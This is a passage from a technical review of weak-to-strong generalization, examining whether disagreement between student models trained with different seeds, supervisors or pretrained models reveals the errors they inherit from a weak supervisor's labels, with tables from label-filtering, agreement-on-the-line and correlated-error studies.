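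They also prove that unlabelled data cannot settle the matter in general. Let *u*, *z* and *v* be independent coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1, and suppose the student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*. The supervisor's answer is 2*u* + *z* + *v*, so the student learns 2*u* + *z*. Now compare two possible truths:

| Correct answer | Supervisor error | Student error |
|---|---|---|
| *u*/2 + *v* | 3.25 | 4.25 |
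| −*u*/2 − *v* | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Training on the supervisor's answers hurts in one case and helps in the other, even though the questions, the supervisor's answers and the student's answers are identical in both. Finding out which case is true requires some correct answers, because in this setting neither training more students on the same supervisor's labels nor asking them more questions can distinguish the two.

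Li and Cai tested their results only on synthetic data. In one set of supervisors they constructed, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no preferred direction and 0.34 when they were structured. They leave open how large the mismatch is in practice. Their exact results cover squared error and linear learners, so they do not directly describe a fine-tuned language model choosing between answers.

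### Filtering out wrong labels

Removing wrong labels before training can help a student copy fewer mistakes. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a dataset with known answers to train a small neural network, the trust function, to predict from a supervisor's internal state whether its answer is correct. The trust function then scores the supervisor's answers to questions from other datasets in the same format, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

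In the tests on general knowledge, the trust function was trained on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, and the students were trained and tested on five other multiple-choice benchmarks. When the supervisor was Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in its family, 98% of the selected labels were correct. The table shows average error rates in per cent. All students in the same row were trained on the same number of examples.

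| Supervisor and student | Supervisor | Student before fine-tuning | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-7B | 56.9 | 34.9 | 30.7 | 26.3 | 26.2 |
| OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-13B | 56.9 | 26.2 | 25.3 | 19.1 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B | 47.4 | 28.0 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B | 47.4 | 20.6 | 14.0 | 12.9 | 13.0 |

Even without filtering, these students copied far fewer mistakes than their supervisors made. The Qwen3-14B student had an error rate of 14.0%, compared with its supervisor's 47.4%, so it repeated at most 30% of its supervisor's mistakes and corrected at least 33 points of error. OLMo2-7B repeated at most 54%. The Qwen3-14B student clearly corrected more mistakes than it repeated, unlike the students in most of Burns and colleagues' runs. One plausible reason is that it already answered 79% of the questions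 correctly before it saw any weak labels.

Weak labels also hurt some model families more than others. Compared with correct labels, random weak labels lowered OLMo2-13B's performance by 6.5 percentage points, but Qwen3-14B's by only 1 point. Filtering removed nearly all of this loss for both models.

Simpler filters did less well. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the supervisor's most confident answers, the error of OLMo2-13B fell only from 25.3% to 24.9%. Burns and colleagues had found that this kind of filter helped only when the weak labels were very bad, about 60% accurate. Another filter kept the questions on which two weak supervisors agreed, so it could not remove mistakes that they shared. It lowered the error of OLMo2-13B to 23.3% but raised that of Qwen3-14B from 14.0% to 14.9%.

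The chess results show that clean labels are only part of the explanation. Of the moves the trust function selected from Qwen3-0.6B, 95% matched the dataset's answers. Qwen3-14B solved 44.1% of the test puzzles after training on these moves, compared with 39.9% after training on correct answers to other puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the remaining wrong moves with the dataset's answers, accuracy fell slightly, to 43.6%. A chess engine rated many of the supposedly wrong moves as equally good or better, so some of the measured label error was not real error. The trust function also favoured easier puzzles, which explained some of the gain for small students but not for large ones. In the OLMo2 family, however, the 13B student solved 41.5% of the puzzles after training on the selected moves, compared with 54.5% after training on correct answers.

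The trust function must be trained on labelled questions, and it worked less well when the format of the task changed. A small labelled sample from the target task also makes it possible to choose a cutoff that limits the share of wrong labels. In one test with a 10% limit, Uzunoğlu and colleagues' cutoff kept 16.1% of the weak labels, and the share of wrong labels stayed within the limit on held-out data.

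The filtering experiments measured how many selected labels were correct and how accurate the students became, but not how many of the supervisor's mistakes the students repeated. A filter based on the supervisor's internal state will tend to miss wrong answers whose internal states resemble those of right answers. If those mistakes follow a pattern, students may learn them more easily than the mistakes the filter removes, so a large drop in wrong labels may not reduce copied mistakes by the same proportion.

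## Do copies that differ only in seed agree on wrong answers?

Seed disagreement fails to reveal a mistake that a student learns from its supervisor only if students trained with other seeds learn it too. Measuring how often this happens would require training several students on the same weak labels with different seeds, then comparing their answers with each other and with the truth. No weak-to-strong study appears to have published this comparison, so the evidence has to come from related experiments.

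Burns and colleagues list estimating error without labels as an open problem. They suggest measuring underspecification, meaning how loosely the weak labels determine which solution the student should learn. Training copies with different seeds would be one way to sample the possible solutions.

An experiment in EleutherAI's *weak to strong* comes close to testing this. EleutherAI trained Llama 3 8B on the answers of a much smaller model, Qwen1.5 0.5B, then relabelled the training questions with the student's own answers and trained a fresh copy of Llama on them. After two rounds, performance had not consistently improved. If copies made largely different mistakes, a fresh copy might have corrected some of the first student's. But the fresh copy may have just imitated its labels, and EleutherAI doesn't report how often the two agreed.

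*EnsemW2S* (2024) combines several weak supervisors trained on the same labelled data, with gains of up to 4 percentage points on questions like those in training. It does not combine copies of a student.

### Spread in accuracy is not disagreement

Studies that train with several seeds usually report how much accuracy varies. For example, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports 80.2% accuracy for a student on one reasoning task, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points over three seeds. The standard deviation measures how much the number of right answers varied, but not which questions each copy got wrong.

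Three copies that each make 100 mistakes on a test of 1,000 questions have the same accuracy. Their seed disagreement can still range from 0%, if they all make the same mistakes, to 20%, if no two of them make a mistake on the same question.

If one copy has 80% accuracy and another has 70%, they must give different answers to at least 10% of the questions. Copies with nearly equal accuracy can still disagree. On QQP, the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, Zhou and colleagues found a standard deviation of only 0.07 points across five seeds, yet two copies disagreed on 4% of the pairs on average.

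### Fine-tuned copies trained on correct labels

Zhou and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on more tasks than the five discussed earlier, all from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language benchmarks. They define consistency as the share of questions on which two copies give the same answer, and correct consistency as the share on which both are correct. They average both figures over the ten possible pairs of five seeds. Seed disagreement is therefore 100% minus consistency, and the rate of shared errors is consistency minus correct consistency.

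All figures in the table except the last column are percentages. The figure after ± is the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds.

| Task | Accuracy | Consistency | Correct consistency | Seed disagreement | Shared errors | Disagreement ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 85.1 ± 0.2 | 94.8 | 82.4 | 5.2 | 12.3 | 0.35 |
| CoLA | 85.4 | 94.2 | 82.5 | 5.8 | 11.7 | 0.40 |
| SST-2 | 95.7 ± 0.7 | 98.1 | 94.6 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 0.44 |
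| RTE (GLUE) | 84.0 ± 0.5 | 92.8 | 80.4 | 7.2 | 12.4 | 0.45 |
| QQP | 92.0 ± 0.1 | 96.0 | 90.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.50 |
| QNLI | 94.5 ± 0.2 | 96.8 | 93.0 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 0.58 |
| WiC | 68.4 ± 2.8 | 79.1 | 58.0 | 20.9 | 21.1 | 0.66 |
| RTE (SuperGLUE) | 69.6 ± 18.2 | 71.8 | 56.6 | 28.2 | 15.2 | 0.93 |
| MultiRC | 79.0 ± 12.2 | 76.2 | 67.1 | 23.8 | 9.1 | 1.14 |
| COPA | 73.2 ± 12.8 | 67.6 | 57.0 | 32.4 | 10.6 | 1.21 |

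The published score for CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, is a correlation, so the accuracy here is calculated from the two consistency figures. Besides CB, the table leaves out MRPC, because an accuracy of 90.3% is incompatible with the reported correct consistency of 52.3%. Zhou and colleagues call the spread in accuracy a variance, but their formula takes the square root, so their figures of 12.8 points on COPA and 0.24 points on BoolQ are already standard deviations.

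On the first seven tasks, seed disagreement is 35% to 66% of the true error. When one copy is wrong, the other makes the same mistake 67% to 83% of the time. For GDE to hold on yes/no questions, that rate would have to be 50%.

The last three tasks come closer to equality or exceed it, but they are also the only tasks where accuracy varied by more than 3 points between seeds. Failed training runs, which Dodge and colleagues observed with BERT in 2020, can explain both.

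On MultiRC, one of the five copies evidently answered "no" to every question. Recall, the share of true "yes" answers that a copy finds, averaged 68.2% with a standard deviation of 38.2 points. Four copies with a recall of 85.3% and one with zero would give almost exactly these figures. If so, the spread in accuracy implies that the failed copy was right about 57% of the time and the others about 84.5%.

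The four successful copies answered "yes" to about 46% of the questions, so each differed from the failed copy on about 46%. Four of the ten pairs include the failed copy. For the average disagreement to be 23.8%, the other six pairs must have disagreed on only about 9% of the questions. The successful copies had an error of 15.5%, so their ratio of disagreement to error is about 0.59, compared with 1.14 for all five copies.

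RTE allows a more direct comparison because it is in both GLUE and SuperGLUE. In the GLUE version, every copy trained successfully, and disagreement was less than half the error. In the SuperGLUE version, Zhou and colleagues used twice the learning rate, accuracy varied by 18 points, and disagreement rose to 0.93 times the error. COPA has only 400 training examples and probably has failed runs too, but its figures are inconclusive.

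The estimate thus appeared to work on RTE and MultiRC because of copies that had not learned the task. Among copies that had learned it, disagreement was much lower than the error on every task that can be checked.

More training data doesn't seem to close the gap. Zhou and colleagues found that consistency correlates moderately (0.41) with the logarithm of training set size, but more data can reduce error as well as disagreement. QQP has about 364,000 training examples and the GLUE version of RTE has about 2,500, yet their ratios are similar, at 0.50 and 0.45.

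These results cover one model, and Zhou and colleagues recommend testing larger ones. Some of the shared errors may also be cases where the copies agree because they are right and the benchmark's answer is wrong. Benchmark mistakes would matter most on tasks like SST-2, where the measured error is only about 4%.

### Wrong labels without a pattern

All these copies learned from correct labels. Training copies on the same wrong labels doesn't make them agree more on wrong answers when the label errors are random.

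*The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks* describes ensembles of ten image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels randomly replaced. After each pass through the data, the researchers recorded what share of the networks gave each training image its training label. For correctly labelled images, this share was usually close to 0 or 1, which means that the networks learned each image at about the same time. Intermediate shares were common for mislabelled images, and their distribution was close to binomial, as it would be if each network had the same independent chance of having memorized the label by that point.

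A likely reason is that correct labels reinforce one another. Many pictures of horses share features, and every network learns the common ones early. A random wrong label on one horse doesn't fit any pattern in the other labels, so chance differences between runs determine when each network memorizes it.

This difference in timing applies to training images. Once every network has memorized a wrong label, they all agree on that image again. As an error estimate, seed disagreement depends on how the networks label new images.

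In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks with different starting weights on the same CIFAR-10 images and the same completely random labels, until the networks had memorized nearly all of them. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, they became more confident but disagreed more as training went on.

In further experiments, Attri and Guth found that the predicted label for a test image was uniformly distributed over the ten classes as the starting weights varied. Two copies would then disagree on 90% of the images, and each would be wrong on 90%, so GDE would hold exactly for copies trained on the same mostly wrong labels.

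These networks therefore can't all be acting as nearest-neighbour classifiers with the same measure of similarity, since their answers would then match.

The parallel with strong students is limited because these were small convolutional networks that started from random weights and trained for up to 100 passes through the data. A student's copies start from the same pretrained weights, train for only a few passes, and might treat mostly the same examples as similar.

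### Wrong labels with a pattern

Many training examples reinforce a supervisor's habitual mistakes, just as many reinforce what it labels correctly. Different copies may therefore learn such a mistake at about the same time.

Human labelling errors give some support for this. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators with networks trained on artificial errors at the same rate. It counted an image as memorized when a network gave any class a probability above 95%. Networks memorized images more easily with human labels, which the paper attributes to annotators making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous pictures.

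*The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks* contains what looks like contrary evidence. On Clothing1M, a set of clothing pictures with naturally occurring label errors, accuracy hardly fell during training, although more than 35% of the labels are thought to be wrong. The thesis cites earlier work reporting that such errors harm networks less than random ones do. The two observations could be compatible if networks learn natural mistakes early, together with the correct labels, because no separate late phase of memorization would then pull accuracy down. The timing method would also have more trouble finding the wrong labels, and the thesis does report that natural errors were harder to deal with than artificial ones. Neither study counts how often two copies make the same mistake on new images.

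An experiment with language models comes closer to that question. *ErrOPD* (2026) studies distillation, in which a student learns from the output probabilities of a teacher. In one test the researchers gave a teacher a patterned flaw by fine-tuning it on lists, 2.2% of which broke off after the seventh item. The teacher then made this error in 2.25% of its answers. They trained eight students with different seeds under each of two objectives, both based on KL divergence:

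- Forward KL penalizes a student for giving too little probability to what the teacher would do.
- Reverse KL penalizes it for doing what the teacher would be unlikely to do, so a student can leave out a rare habit at little cost.

Under forward KL, 1.5% of the students' answers contained the error after 84 training steps. The students' tendency to make it shifted by a similar amount in every seed, between 7.6 and 9.1 nats (a logarithmic unit; 7.6 nats is a factor of about 2,000). Under reverse KL, none of 6,400 answers contained the error.

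Whether a student acquired the flaw thus depended heavily on the objective and little on the seed. The ordinary loss of Burns and colleagues is equivalent to forward KL for training the student, because cross-entropy against the supervisor's probabilities differs from forward KL only by an amount that the student can't change. The parallel is limited, though, because these students were distilled from a teacher with an implanted flaw. The error also remained rare in each student's answers, so the eight students shared a tendency to make it more than they shared a set of wrong answers.

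*The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks* proves, under several simplifying assumptions, that when the test error of all linear regression models in an ensemble rises at the same time, their disagreement on test data rises too. Rising disagreement would then be a sign that the models have begun to fit the label errors.

But in this setting, the warning disappears with enough training. With a small enough learning rate, each step of gradient descent shrinks the difference between any two of the models, because they train on the same labels. Eventually they all reach the same solution and stop disagreeing, as in the regression setting of Charikar and colleagues.

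### Two causes of shared errors

Copies of a strong student may make the same mistakes for at least two reasons. They start from the same pretrained model, which may lack some knowledge or rely on a misleading feature, and they learn from the same wrong labels. Existing experiments only partly separate these causes.

| Experiment | Same pretrained model | Same wrong labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
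| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | No | On seven tasks, a copy repeats 67–83% of its partner's mistakes |
| Jiang and colleagues, CIFAR | No | No | Disagreement is 9–13% below error |
| Attri and Guth | No | Yes, random | Copies disagree strongly on new images |
| *ErrOPD* | Yes | Yes, patterned | All eight seeds acquire the tendency under forward KL |

The contrast between the first two rows suggests, but doesn't prove, that starting from the same pretrained model adds to shared errors. The tasks and models differ, and in both cases the copies also share their training data and architecture. In the PACS experiments, copies that started from random weights also shared many mistakes, and pretraining often brought disagreement closer to error. The RoBERTa results show that shared errors can be common without any weak labels. So if seed disagreement underestimates a weakly supervised student's error,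 that alone doesn't show that the student copied its supervisor.

The two causes correspond to the two terms in Li and Cai's formula, the student's own error and the inherited error, and neither depends on a seed. The total error is the sum of these two terms when the student is the closest available function to its labels. Other linear learners, such as those that stop training early, have a third term because a wrong label can partly cancel the student's own bias. Correcting some labels could then make such a student less accurate.

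The pretrained model also influences which label errors do harm. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses this with the student's kernel, a table of how similar each pair of examples is in the student's internal representation. The main directions of this table correspond to the broad patterns that the student generalizes from. If the supervisor's errors line up with these directions, the student repeats them on new questions. The student can also fit errors along the remaining directions during training, but those have little effect on new questions. Since all copies start from the same pretrained representation, they are likely to be vulnerable to the same errors.

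The supervisor's answers to the test questions give a first indication of where a shared mistake comes from. If two copies give the same wrong answer to a question the supervisor gets right, they cannot have copied it from the supervisor, although they may have learned it from wrong labels on similar questions. If the supervisor gives that wrong answer too, the copies may have learned it from the labels, or they may have given it anyway because of the pretrained model.

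A control group of copies of the same pretrained model, trained on the same questions with correct labels, would separate these possibilities better. If two copies shared errors on 12% of the test with correct labels and on 20% with weak labels, the wrong labels would have added a net 8 percentage points of shared errors. A third group, trained on correct labels flipped at random at the supervisor's error rate, would show whether the pattern of the label errors matters or only their number. Burns and colleagues compared students trained on such label sets, but they compared accuracy rather than shared errors.

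### When disagreement remains useful

Disagreement between copies can still be useful when they share labels. A student that stops training early may have learned only some of its supervisor's mistakes, and different copies may have learned different ones. Suppose a single habitual mistake affects 100 yes/no questions, and each copy that has learned it gets all of them wrong, while the other copies get all of them right.

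| Share of copies that have learned the mistake | Expected errors per copy | Expected disagreements per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 18 |
| 25% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 75% | 75 | 37.5 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 |

Early in this process, disagreement overstates the error and would give a clear warning. After the halfway point, disagreement falls while the error keeps rising, so a drop during training could mean that the copies are becoming more accurate or that they are all learning the same mistake. The early warning also appears only if the copies learn the mistake at different times. Networks do this with random label errors, but all copies may learn a strongly patterned mistake almost at once.

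Seed disagreement is a more reliable estimate of error when the label errors have no pattern. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, students largely averaged out randomly flipped labels. Students that do memorize such errors may carry them over to new questions in ways that differ from copy to copy, as the networks of Attri and Guth did. In both cases, the random errors would not lead all copies to the same wrong answer.

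Copies are also less likely to agree on a wrong answer when a task has many possible answers. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes models that learn arithmetic by labelling slightly harder problems for themselves. When the researchers trained copies on identical multiplication problems with different seeds, accuracy on harder problems varied widely. A majority vote among the copies gave more reliable labels, so they cannot all have made the same mistakes. Two copies that make independent errors in a long multiplication will rarely get the same wrong number, so most of these errors show up as disagreement. Copies that have all learned the same wrong method would still agree on the wrong number.

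Disagreement can also reveal a copy whose training has failed. On MultiRC, one of the five copies answered "no" to every question. Anyone could have identified it by comparing the copies' answers, without knowing the correct ones.

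## Does varying more than the random seed help?

Comparing students can reveal a mistake only if some students make it and others don't. Students that differ only in seed have the same training questions, weak supervisor and pretrained model, so they can share mistakes caused by any of these. Varying one of them as well can expose the mistakes that depend on it.

| What differs between students | Mistakes it can expose | Mistakes it leaves hidden |
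|---|---|---|
| Data order | Those that depend on when an example appears in training | Nearly all that come from the labels or the pretrained model |
| Initial output layer | Those on points that the training data leave open | Those that recur in the weak labels |
| Subset of the questions | Those that come from a few unusual examples | Those that recur throughout the questions |
| Fresh questions, same supervisor | Accidents of the question sample | The supervisor's systematic mistakes |
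| Different supervisor | Those peculiar to one supervisor | Those that both supervisors make, and those from the pretrained model |
| Different pretrained model | Those peculiar to one model's pretraining | Those that both students learn from the labels, or that both models bring from pretraining |

As with separate training data, each added source of variation can only raise expected disagreement or leave it unchanged. Let h_k be the share of copies that answer k under one supervisor. If each student gets its own randomly drawn supervisor as well as its own seed, then

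expected disagreement = average seed disagreement + average over questions of Σ_k Var(h_k),

where Var(h_k) is the variance of h_k from one supervisor to the next. The same formula applies to question samples or pretrained models. The added term is zero on any question where h_k is the same under every supervisor, for instance because all of them make the same mistake and every student learns it.

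### Fresh questions from the same supervisor

The easiest change is to train each student on its own random subset of the weakly labelled questions. If each subset contains a tenth of the questions, two students share only about a tenth of their training questions. But each student then learns from far fewer examples, so their disagreement estimates the error of a student that is probably less accurate than one trained on all the questions.

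Using new questions avoids this drawback, because the supervisor can label as many as are collected. In the CIFAR experiments, training on separate data closed the gap between disagreement and error. But those images had correct labels, whereas a second sample of weakly labelled questions contains mistakes by the same supervisor.

Suppose the supervisor always mislabels one kind of question, and a student picks up the mistake after seeing a single example. If this kind makes up 0.1% of all questions, a sample of 1,000 questions contains none of them about 37% of the time. Two students trained on separate samples then disagree on such questions nearly half the time. If the kind makes up 5% of all questions, a sample contains about 50 examples, so every student learns the mistake and none disagree about it.

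Fresh questions therefore reveal the rare mistakes but not the common ones, which add much more to the true error. Larger samples don't help, since even rare mistakes then appear in every sample. If the CIFAR result carries over to weak labels, fresh questions should bring disagreement between students closer to student-supervisor disagreement, which leaves out any supervisor mistakes the student repeats.

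### Agreement-on-the-line

The best evidence on the initial output layer comes from a related method for estimating accuracy on shifted data, meaning data unlike the training data. Across many models, accuracy on shifted data often rises in a straight line with accuracy on familiar data, which come from the same source as the training data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement between pairs of neural networks then falls on almost the same line:

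Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + *b*

Φ⁻¹(agreement on shifted data) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar data) + *b*

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, stretches the scale near 0 and 1, which makes the points fit a line better. The second equation does not involve correct answers, so one can fit *a* and *b* from agreement alone. With a network's measured accuracy on familiar data, the first equation then predicts its accuracy on shifted data.

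For CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set built to reproduce the CIFAR-10 test set, agreement gave *a* = 0.857 and *b* = −0.205. These values predict 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 for a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted to true accuracies predicts 87.9%.

Unlike GDE, this method does not require agreement to equal accuracy, so it works for pairs of networks with different architectures, for which the two rates differ. Agreement can also show when the method is likely to fail, because it tends not to follow a straight line when accuracy doesn't. On images of cancer tissue, a straight line explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement.

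### Why the output layer mattered most

Many of these networks were trained from scratch for tens or hundreds of passes through the data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests whether the pattern also holds for foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and then lightly fine-tuned. For images, the researchers trained only a linear output layer on top of CLIP, a pretrained image model. For language, they fine-tuned all the weights of GPT2-Medium or OPT-125M.

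They varied one thing at a time. In one set of copies the output layer started from different random weights, in another the data order changed, and in a third each copy received its own random 10% of the training data. They also stopped training after different numbers of passes, because fitting a line requires a range of accuracies. The table gives the average error of the predicted score on shifted data, as a percentage of the true score.

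| What differed | CIFAR-10 to corrupted images | SQuAD to Amazon reviews | SQuAD to Reddit posts | MNLI to SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial output layer | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Data order | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Subset of the data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

SQuAD asks models to find the answer to a question in a text. MNLI and SNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another.

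Copies trained with a different data order or subset agreed almost as often on shifted data as on familiar data, even though their accuracy dropped, so the fitted line predicts too small a drop. When copies started with different output layers, their agreement fell on shifted data by about enough to match the drop in accuracy.

The researchers suspect that lightly fine-tuned copies stay close to their pretrained weights and so return to the same pretrained behaviour when the data change. They don't prove why the output layer behaves differently. For a linear output layer, a possible reason is that gradient descent hardly changes the weights along directions in which the training examples barely vary, so those weights stay near their starting values. Shifted data may vary along these directions, in which case copies with different starting weights give different answers, while copies that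 differ only in data order still have the same weights there.

This ranking of the sources doesn't always hold. All three sources preserved agreement-on-the-line in networks trained from scratch and in GPT2 when it generated its answers in words, although the GPT2 test had no new output layer, so the researchers randomized a small set of added weights instead. When they trained only an output layer on GPT2-Medium for the shift from MNLI to SNLI, random subsets did slightly better than random output layers (5.3% error versus 5.9%).

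In their language experiments, Burns and colleagues started the output layers from pretrained weights, so a new seed did not vary the output layer's starting weights, which mattered most in this result. Starting each copy with a random output layer would probably make the copies disagree more, particularly on unfamiliar questions. But their disagreement can only show what the training data leave undetermined. If thousands of weak labels contain the same mistake, copies with different output layers will all tend to learn it.

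### The missing correct labels

Agreement-on-the-line cannot simply replace GDE in weak supervision, because it requires correct labels to measure a network's accuracy on familiar data. The method uses these labels to correct for any difference between agreement and accuracy on that data.

The correction can be large. The 2024 study also used agreement directly as an estimate of accuracy, as GDE does, for a collection of models that differed in their output layers and the pretrained models they were built on. On four shifted versions of SQuAD, the direct estimate was off by 23% to 27%, compared with 2% to 6% for agreement-on-the-line. On the shift from MNLI to SNLI, the two methods had about the same error, at 2.5% and 2.9%.

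For a weakly supervised student, the only available labels on familiar questions are the supervisor's answers. Scoring the student against those answers would measure its agreement with the supervisor instead of its accuracy. In the earlier 1,000-question example, the student matches its supervisor on 90% of questions but is right on only 80%, so the method would start 10 percentage points too high. At best, the method would predict how often the student would match the supervisor on shifted questions.

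Wrong training labels may also disturb the linear relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can destroy this relation or even reverse it, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on shifted data. They prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's error on shifted data and find the effect in synthetic and real datasets.

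### Different pretrained models

Training two different pretrained models on the same weak labels can expose mistakes that one of them brings from pretraining. Results from image models suggest that this could be a strong source of variation. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared models with 74% to 78% ImageNet accuracy against a standard network. The share of images that only one of the two models got right was smallest when they differed only in starting weights. It was larger, in increasing order, when they differed in training settings, architecture, training objective and dataset. Since accuracy hardly varied, a larger share means that both models were wrong on fewer images.

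Their most different pair shows how much such models can complement each other. The standard network was 76.5% accurate, and ALIGN, trained on a different dataset with a different objective, was 75.5% accurate. Combining the two models' predictions raised accuracy to 83.4%.

Language models from different companies have more in common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong.

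| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance rates assume that a wrong model picks one of the wrong options at random. Every pair on Hugging Face exceeded its chance rate, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong.

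Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even after controlling for company and architecture. In Kim and colleagues' regression, when two HELM models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often if each is one standard deviation above average in accuracy than if both are average. On Hugging Face the difference is 5 points.

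Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which they call CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

CAPA compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance. Observed agreement is the probability that the two give the same answer when each samples from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the probability that two independent models would agree if they had the same average probability on the correct answer as the pair being compared. CAPA is 0 for models that agree as often as chance predicts, and positive for models that agree more. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy, compared models from different developers within each band, and found that CAPA rose with accuracy. If the trend continues,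 a second pretrained model will reveal less about the most capable students than about weaker ones.

More recent measurements also show high overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The vote also included weaker models, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that counting providers or model families can overstate how diverse a group of models is.

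Correlations between forecasting errors are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no questions about future events, where the error is the predicted probability minus the outcome (0 or 1). Three models that answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, so part of the correlation reflects outcomes that nobody could have foreseen. Some answers may also have been in the training data.

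### From correlated errors to disagreement

None of these figures directly says whether disagreement is too low. Suppose two models have the same error rate. Let *w* be the share of one model's mistakes on which the other is also wrong, and *g* the rate at which they agree when both are wrong. The other model repeats a mistake with probability *gw* and is right with probability 1 − *w*. Disagreement is below the error rate when *gw* is larger than 1 − *w*, which means

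*w* > 1 / (1 + *g*).

At HELM's average *g* of 0.6, disagreement underestimates error if more than 62.5% of the questions each model gets wrong are ones the other also gets wrong. If *g* is at the chance rate of one third, the threshold is 75%.

For yes/no questions, the correlation ρ between two models' right-or-wrong records is enough. If both have error *e*, they disagree on a share 2*e*(1 − *e*)(1 − ρ) of the questions, and therefore

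disagreement / error = 2(1 − *e*)(1 − ρ).

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average ρ of 0.68 between separate runs of the same language model. A single run was right about 70% of the time. Two runs with these figures would disagree on 13% of yes/no questions, less than half their error rate of 30%. Disagreement would equal the error rate if ρ were about 0.29. At the reported ρ, ten runs carry about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. The runs differed in their sampled answers rather than in their training, so they are only a rough guide to separately trained copies of a student.

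Agreement among different models also seems to be more useful for ranking them than for measuring their accuracy. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) tested two methods that estimate each model's accuracy from the whole group's answers, without correct labels. Both ranked the models almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97 between estimated and true ranks. But both overestimated every model's accuracy, by an average of 14 percentage points for one method and 10 for the other.

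### Hard questions or similar models?

Two unrelated models can fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each answer option its own difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

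Jo and colleagues got a contrasting result in their second experiment, in which they trained random forests (collections of decision trees) to predict people's incomes. When they analysed the forests alone, the forests seemed to make independent errors, because the statistical model had counted any question that they all got wrong as hard. The correlation appeared only after Jo and colleagues added other types of models that could answer some of those questions. They conclude that the amount of excess correlation depends on which models one compares and what one counts as independent. Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend with capability.

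This dispute matters less for estimating error, because disagreement misses a wrong answer that the students share, whatever its cause. The cause does matter for choosing a remedy, since using a different pretrained model may not help if the question is hard for every such model.

### What a second supervisor adds

A different supervisor can directly expose a systematic mistake in the weak labels. If only one of two supervisors treats "incredible" as a sign of a positive film review, their students may disagree about negative reviews that contain the word. The trend with accuracy that Kim and colleagues found may even help here, since weak supervisors are less accurate and so may make more varied mistakes.

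Weak-to-strong experiments by Goel and colleagues suggest that students pick up things from their particular supervisor. The researchers used the confidence loss to train three students with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion. The experiments covered 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues. The researchers divided the test questions by whether the supervisor was right and whether the same strong model would have been right if trained on correct labels.

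When the supervisor was right and the strong model trained on correct labels was wrong, the student was right 42% of the time, so it had probably learned some of those answers from the supervisor. When the strong model was right and the supervisor was wrong, the student was right 72% of the time and repeated the supervisor's mistake the other 28%. A different supervisor could expose some of those repeated mistakes if it doesn't make them too.

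Students also gained more from training when their answers had been less similar to the supervisor's beforehand. The correlation between CAPA and the gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor. Choosing a second supervisor unlike the student may therefore change the second student's accuracy as well as which mistakes it makes.

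### Two students with different expected errors

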